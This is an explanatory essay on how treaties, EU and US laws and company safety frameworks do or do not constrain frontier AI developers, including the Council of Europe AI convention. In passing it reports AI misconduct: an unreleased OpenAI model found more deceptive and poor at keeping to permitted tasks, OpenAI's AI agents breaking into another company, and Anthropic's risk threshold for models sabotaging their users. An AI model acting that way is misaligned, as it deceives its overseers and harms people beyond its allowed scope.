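# Can international AI agreements and safety rules limit what AI developers decide for themselves?

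## What it would mean to constrain an AI developer

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Like other firms, they are subject to contract, criminal and negligence law. But until recently, almost no law dealt specifically with building AI models, and nobody outside these companies had a formal say in which model they built next or when they sold it. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws aimed at the most capable models, governments have negotiated agreements on AI, and the companies have published safety policies. Most of this activity was still voluntary when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

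Developer independence is a company's freedom to decide four things about its AI: what to train, what to use internally, what to release and to whom, and what to disclose. A rule can restrict one of these decisions without restricting the others.

### The four decisions

Deciding what to train means committing chips, staff and money. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Under several laws, extra duties apply above a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP (a hundred million billion billion operations). Compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer can work it out before anyone has tested the model.

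Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability, however. Developers can improve a model's answers by using more computing power when it runs, which training thresholds don't count. Training has also become more efficient. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A law that applies only to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP would not cover them.

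In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded that same month to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The companies would be limiting themselves, since no outside body would set the limits or decide whether a laboratory had met the condition for crossing one.

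Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model within the company, whether or not it later releases the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development because the model is already doing useful work, though only for the organisation that built it. That work can be more sensitive than anything a customer's chatbot does. Employees may use a version that complies with any request, since refusals get in the way of research, and they may let it change experimental code or start new training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code.

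Developers' internal models can also be well ahead of the ones they sell. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. In the same season, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe an argument among staff at both companies about training, internal use and release. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, some to sell narrower products with limited outside access, and some to stop training stronger models.

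Developers can release a model to varying degrees. A company can offer it to the public through a chatbot. It can also sell access through a programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests to the company's servers, and it can let those customers adapt the model to their needs. In each case, the developer can watch how people use the model, change it or switch it off. If the company instead releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights") and run it on their own machines. Researchers and small firms benefit greatly from this, but users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

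*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks, including the EU's, require a company to give its reasons for going ahead with a release. This is less demanding than requiring permission, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable.

The last decision, what to disclose, affects what outsiders can know about the other three. Developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, problems during training and internal test results. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted material. Developers have tended to become less open. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code,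 parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

Companies sometimes volunteer information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power. Anthropic also said it planned to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But Anthropic chose those measurements, and competitors remain free to publish nothing similar.

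### Where the developers are

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Europe has developers too, such as Mistral in France, and Epoch lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom. But Stanford HAI counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, and found more than ten times as many data centres in the United States as in any other country.

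A developer's location matters because its home government has powers that foreign governments lack. If its laws allow, a home government can compel staff to testify, inspect the company's offices and order it to stop an activity. A foreign government can mostly control only what happens in its own market. The US and Chinese governments therefore have the most direct power over nearly all frontier developers. Other governments have to rely on developers' access to their customers, agreements with the US and China, or control over supplies that developers need.

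### Treaties, regulations, national laws and promises

A treaty binds the states that join it. It applies to companies only through domestic law, either a new statute that a member state passes to carry out the treaty or an existing one that already meets its requirements. The Council of Europe's convention on AI works this way. If a state signs and then does nothing, it may breach its obligations to the other members, but the companies on its territory carry on as before.

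By contrast, an EU regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in the member states, with no national law needed to put it into effect, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *European Union regulations*. The EU's AI Act is such a regulation. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, whereas other regulators had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations.

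The EU AI Act is legislation shared by 27 countries, not a global treaty, though people often call it an international agreement. The United States and China have no obligations under it, but companies based there must follow it if they fall within its scope. *Article 2* covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider has its offices. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks and go into many products, and placing it on the market means making it available commercially in the EU for the first time. Article 2 limits this extraterritorial reach by excluding research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

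National and state laws bind companies within the government's territory, and sometimes companies that sell into it. A statute has to pass a legislature, but an executive order needs only an official with the right legal power, so it can be issued quickly and withdrawn just as quickly. In a federal country, different levels of government can also move in different directions. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that US federal policy moved towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

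Voluntary commitments are promises, and the most developed are safety frameworks, in which a company sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The company writes the framework, interprets it and can amend it. Voluntary commitments can also be tied to law. Companies may choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but following it is one way to show that they meet duties the AI Act imposes on them whether or not they sign.

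### Five questions about any rule

Knowing what type of instrument a rule is does not settle whether it changes what a developer does. That depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Does a duty bind the company itself?
2. Does the enforcer have jurisdiction over the company?
3. Can anyone detect a breach?
4. Is the sanction large enough to matter?
5. Does the rule survive political and commercial pressure?

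A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. A laboratory has all its staff and servers in San Francisco and sells access to its models online to customers in Paris and Singapore. It has finished a stronger model, which its engineers have used in-house for three months, and now wants to sell access to it.

If the United States and France joined a treaty requiring members to keep advanced AI under human oversight, the laboratory would have no duty under it until one of them put that requirement into domestic law. The AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties directly on the laboratory once it offers the model in Paris. The laboratory's own safety framework applies to the model everywhere, but only as a promise.

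A government's authority over an AI developer depends on where the developer has customers and offices. The laboratory's sales in Paris give the EU authority over it, and the laboratory can weaken that authority by leaving the French market and continuing to serve Singapore. It might still fall under the EU AI Act, which also covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU, because a client in Singapore might send its results to a Paris office. Singapore's government has authority over sales on its own territory, but if it has issued only voluntary guidance, it has no binding requirements to enforce. California can regulate the laboratory because it is based there. Bengio and colleagues list relocation to escape stricter rules among the problems that countries struggle to handle without coordination, though they also note drawbacks of coordination, such as slow negotiations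 and less room for each country to experiment.

Detection is hardest during the three months of in-house use. Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals, so regulators cannot independently tell what systems exist, what they can do or what staff use them for. They compare this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. California's law covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in it, so the state would depend largely on the laboratory's own reports and on whistleblowers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than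 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

If the laboratory earns $2 billion a year, including $300 million from the EU, a $10 million fine for a breach is less than two days' revenue. If the chance of getting caught is one in five, the expected cost falls to $2 million, and a company that fears losing customers to a faster competitor may accept that cost. Losing the right to sell in the EU would cost 15% of revenue, which is much harder to ignore. Neither penalty would undo every breach. If the laboratory had published the model's weights, a regulator could still fine it, but the copies in Paris and Singapore would keep working.

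A rule that passes all these tests can still change. In July 2026, less than two years after the AI Act entered into force, the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026). The amendment relaxed the Act in some ways and tightened it in others. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the legislature's reasons for postponing the dates for high-risk systems, adding two prohibitions, and giving new enforcement powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and a government that believes its rivals are holding back less may be reluctant to slow its own companies. The San Francisco laboratory's home government could object to the French rules on the laboratory's behalf, or it could tighten its own. The safety framework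 is the most directly exposed to commercial pressure. If a competitor releases a similar model first, the laboratory's managers can rewrite the promise that was holding theirs back.

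## Voluntary commitments and company safety frameworks

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also lists Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. By February 2025 the UK government had added more organisations to its official list.

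Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that the companies would release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The UK government said that last promise was for extreme cases. The promise covers training as well as release, so on paper it goes further than many laws.

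The commitments set no penalty, however, and each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. Some signatories did not produce a framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers that had published one in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes ten of the original sixteen signatories, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

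### From a capability test to a decision

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. A company first describes a way its models could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes a serious possibility, and tests its models to see how close they are. If a model reaches the threshold, or the tests cannot rule it out, the company must add particular safeguards. Managers then decide whether those safeguards are good enough for the company to continue.

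One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to give people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, and "red-teaming", in which people try to get around the protections. Anthropic also rewards outsiders who find weaknesses and takes measures to prevent theft of the model's weights.

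In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before. Under the two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. The finding therefore affected how OpenAI handled Astra inside the company before release.

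The companies watch for different dangers. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (systems that might sabotage the people relying on them). It has no separate threshold for hacking. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also identifies dangerous levels of capability. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version merged misalignment and automated AI research into one risk area and required stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals.

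Some thresholds are hard to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

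In July 2026 Anthropic revised this definition so that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend might continue, whereas it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But a laboratory could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research and remain below the threshold, as long as something else was holding progress back.

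Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the model has, and the public version of the risk report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must also obtain an external review of the report.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks. The same two officers propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

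At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a "safety case", a documented argument that the risks are acceptable, before the company deploys a model widely. The commentary on Google's April revision called the new governance section thin and found that the company still relied on its own judgement. No regulator or outside evaluator has a veto under any of the three frameworks.

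### Promises to pause

The system of safety levels in Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outpaced the necessary precautions, in the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment. An October 2024 revision relaxed the testing schedule but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

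Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It said the new version drew on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It publishes its goals for improving safety but states that they are not hard commitments.

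Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. It said the world could then end up less safe than if nobody had paused. When it changed the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

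Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can show strong protections, Anthropic will delay as needed to match those protections. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak protections. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

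In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax, or "adjust", its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done this, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions stop OpenAI from quietly copying the least careful company, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

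According to ConductAtlas, Google similarly acknowledges that protecting its models from theft brings the full benefit only if the rest of the industry does the same. This is clearly true of some risks. If a criminal can download an equally dangerous model elsewhere, Google's security does little to stop them. The reasoning works less well for harm that a company's own model might cause inside the company, such as sabotaging its research, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make that harm less likely.

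Anthropic's rewrite also started a dispute about what the company had originally promised. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company's hands. Elsewhere in the discussion, a binding commitment to pause unilaterally is described as an impression that people could easily have formed and that Anthropic was responsible for. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter commentary, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing safety promises from any laboratory. The word "implicitly" in the original text left some room for argument, but a reader of the 2023 policy could reasonably have expected a pause that did not depend on competitors. The 2026 version contains no such promise.

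### How well companies have kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) assessed sixteen companies that had agreed to eight commitments negotiated by the US government from 2023 onwards. The commitments covered areas such as testing, security and research on AI's risks to society. The researchers broke each commitment into specific actions and searched for public evidence that each company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

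These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get zero. The eleven companies may have protected their weights, but the public had no way to tell whether they had kept the promise.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) instead graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could have made much of the possible improvement by copying competitors. The study graded only what companies wrote down, and a company can be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires.

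Vague wording makes compliance harder to judge. If a company promises "sufficient" protection without defining it, an outsider will struggle to prove a breach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the structure of the 2025 version more sensible than that of the previous one and welcomes its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they would work.

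### Two decisions to hold back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests. The company confirmed the decision (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

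This is good evidence that internal standards can change a commercial decision. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and it gave up a planned product in a competitive market. But the decision was about release and did not by itself settle what staff could do with the model internally. The company also wrote the tests and set the pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a model would have to be to fail. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

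Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic had decided on 30 November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei, who announced the decision, said no specific incident had prompted the delay, which accompanied an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead described a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

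*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the pause, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. The rise counts against the assumption that markets always punish caution. But a single day's share price is little guide to how investors would react to a delay of a year, or to one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

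### Outside reviewers

A company's account of its own safety is more credible if somebody else has checked it. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, identifies two changes for the worse. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and it had discovered a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but nobody inside or outside the company had noticed it for eleven months.

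METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, this reason for reassurance will weaken as the models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

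Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could find weaknesses in its reasoning more easily than facts it had left out.

METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

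Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers could not examine much of it. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the risk under study, but withholding them means the public has to take part of the assessment on trust. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

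In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot do the job Amodei has in mind for it, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and works in a building that also hosts employees of AI companies. METR discloses the ties and the shared building, and its October review suggests that they have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. But Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Anthropic still has that power after a critical review, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings.

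### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees can notice problems that visiting reviewers miss, but they depend on the company for their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

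The researchers disagreed. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies so that advanced AI could still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

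OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rules about what staff could share, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty. Other employees may become more cautious about speaking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

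Under Anthropic's policy, employees can report suspected violations anonymously, the company promises not to retaliate, and no agreement with an employee may forbid raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside party to check whether it has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions about risk were good.

### Speed and the power to rewrite

The main argument for self-regulation is that AI changes faster than legislation. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and still listed the July version as current in early December. Some revisions fixed practical problems. In 2024, for example, the company extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because under the shorter interval staff had tested often instead of improving their tests. It also stopped asking its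 board to approve specific tests in advance, since the best tests changed too often. A legislature would have struggled to keep up with changes like these. According to GovAI, company frameworks also gave lawmakers a basis for rules in California, New York and the EU.

But a company can use the same freedom to make its rules easier to meet. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skills to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said that the danger the standard addressed came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. That may be right, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree before it made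 the change.

Some revisions have tightened the rules. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic reduced the number of employees guaranteed access to an unredacted risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. It cited the company's growth and the need to protect sensitive information.

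The case for speed is strongest for test methods, which go out of date as models improve, and much weaker for the duty to act on a bad result. Anthropic's main stated reason for dropping its promise to pause was that competitors might carry on with weaker protections while it paused, not that the science of testing had advanced. A law that applied to all developers would address the problem of competitors directly, and it could set the duty to act while leaving developers free to update their tests. Anthropic partly accepts this argument. It writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate.

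Some of these promises now overlap with law. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice. The California law makes parts of such frameworks enforceable. OpenAI said its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI remains free to change those additional practices.

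## The Council of Europe convention on AI

A company cannot rewrite a treaty as it can its own safety framework. But the Council of Europe convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, applies to developers only through the governments that join it, and it leaves those governments a great deal of choice.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. It opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations. China did not take part, and it could join only after the convention takes effect and if every party agreed to invite it.

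### What states must do

Most of the duties in the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards a goal, such as protecting privacy and equality, making sure that someone is accountable for harm, or preventing the use of AI to undermine courts and other democratic institutions. The convention covers an AI system's whole lifecycle, from design to retirement, where the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

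Article 16 is the provision closest to the concerns of company safety frameworks. It requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems, including monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, those measures must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but it decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights. The convention has no compute threshold and no list of dangerous capabilities.

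The word "maintain" means that a state whose existing laws already meet a goal need not pass new ones. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the convention, which is not an authoritative interpretation, governments may use legislation, but also guidance, measures with no legal force, or agreements with industry that support self-regulation.

### Security, defence and research

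The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. This exemption depends on the purpose of the work, not on who does it, so it can cover a company working for an intelligence agency. If the same company sells the same model to hospitals, the convention still covers that use.

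The research exemption matters more to developers' independence. The convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most decisions about what to train would therefore fall outside it, at least at first. According to the explanatory report, once a developer makes a system available, the system should in principle comply, including in its design and development. A government could then ask how the developer built it.

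The convention is less clear about internal deployment because it does not specify to whom a system must be available. A government could argue that a model is available for use if thousands of employees rely on it every day, and the developer could reply that its work on the model is still research.

One duty applies even to research. Parties must, as appropriate, share information with each other about significant risks, including risks in research and the private sector. But governments owe this duty only to each other, and they can share only what they know. The convention does not itself require developers to tell their governments anything.

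### Remedies and oversight

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to reject someone's claim for a welfare benefit. Under Article 14, the state must make sure that relevant information about the system and its use is recorded, that the claimant can get enough information to contest the decision, and that the claimant can complain to an authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which the explanatory report says should include human review in such cases. Where the context calls for it, parties must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

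A state owes these remedies only as far as its other international obligations require them and its legal system allows. The documentation duty covers systems that could "significantly affect" human rights, and each state decides which systems those are. The remedies also suit a benefits claimant, who has a decision to challenge, better than someone harmed by a criminal's use of a chatbot, who may never learn that AI was involved.

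Each party must assign one or more domestic bodies to oversee compliance. These bodies must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources they need. A state can choose an existing body, such as its data protection authority.

At the international level, a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the member governments, discusses problems and can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the convention. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each government must send the conference a report on what it has done. The conference has no fixed meeting schedule.

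The convention provides for no fines, international inspections or court of its own, so any fine or inspection a company faces would have to come from domestic law. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, they must look for a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. A party can leave by giving notice, which takes effect after roughly three to four months.

The European Court of Human Rights could still give the convention some force. The court often draws on other treaties when it interprets human rights law, and Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the convention's principles could guide how that law develops. A judgment against a European government might then push it to regulate companies more strictly. But the court only hears complaints against the Council of Europe's member states, so it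 has no jurisdiction over the United States or over companies.

### The choice in Article 3(1)(b)

The convention treats companies differently depending on whom they work for. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private activity, including most of what a frontier developer does. A party must "address risks and impacts" from this activity, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which option it has chosen, and it can change its declaration at any time.

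The second option can require very little of governments. According to the explanatory report, they must address private-sector risks but do not necessarily have to legislate, and voluntary measures can be enough. The drafters expected governments that chose this option to develop their approach over time.

According to Stoyanova, the drafts of 2022 and early 2023 went further. They defined AI "providers" and "users", applied to both public and private actors, and gave individuals specific rights, such as access to records and human review. In the July 2023 draft, the negotiators removed the direct regulation of companies and most of those rights. Civil society groups blamed the involvement of countries such as the United States for weakening the text. The governments' negotiating positions remain confidential, so Stoyanova considers any one state's influence difficult to document.

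The Dutch government's treaty database entry on Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed declarations from three signatories as of October 2026. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU made the same commitment when it ratified the convention in May 2026, and said it would do this through the AI Act. Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" but did not name any.

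The EU's declaration is much more informative than Ukraine's because it points to the AI Act, which sets out what a company must do, who supervises it and the penalties for a breach. Ukraine could keep its promise with either a strict statute or a voluntary code. Stoyanova finds the convention's two options for companies hard to tell apart in principle, because a state that applies the convention's broad principles to companies has wide discretion over how to do so. The domestic law behind a declaration is a better guide to its effect than the option the state picked.

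The AI Act was already in force when the EU ratified the convention, and the EU's earlier decision to sign provided for carrying out the convention exclusively through the Act and other EU law. A developer that was complying with the Act on 14 May therefore had nothing new to do on 15 May. The declaration refers to companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. It does not mention training, or a developer's use of its own model outside the EU.

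Ratification could matter more if the EU later weakened the Act. Once the convention is in force, the EU would still owe the other parties a duty to address risks from private companies. Those parties could raise the change at the conference, but they could not make the EU restore the old rules.

### Signatures and ratifications

The convention was not yet in force in early December 2026. A state that has signed it must also ratify it to become a party. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe.

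Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but only two signatories had ratified the convention by early December. The EU ratified on 15 May. Because it is not a member state of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the treaty office's monthly log, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (Council of Europe, 2026). The November log had no new entry for the convention.

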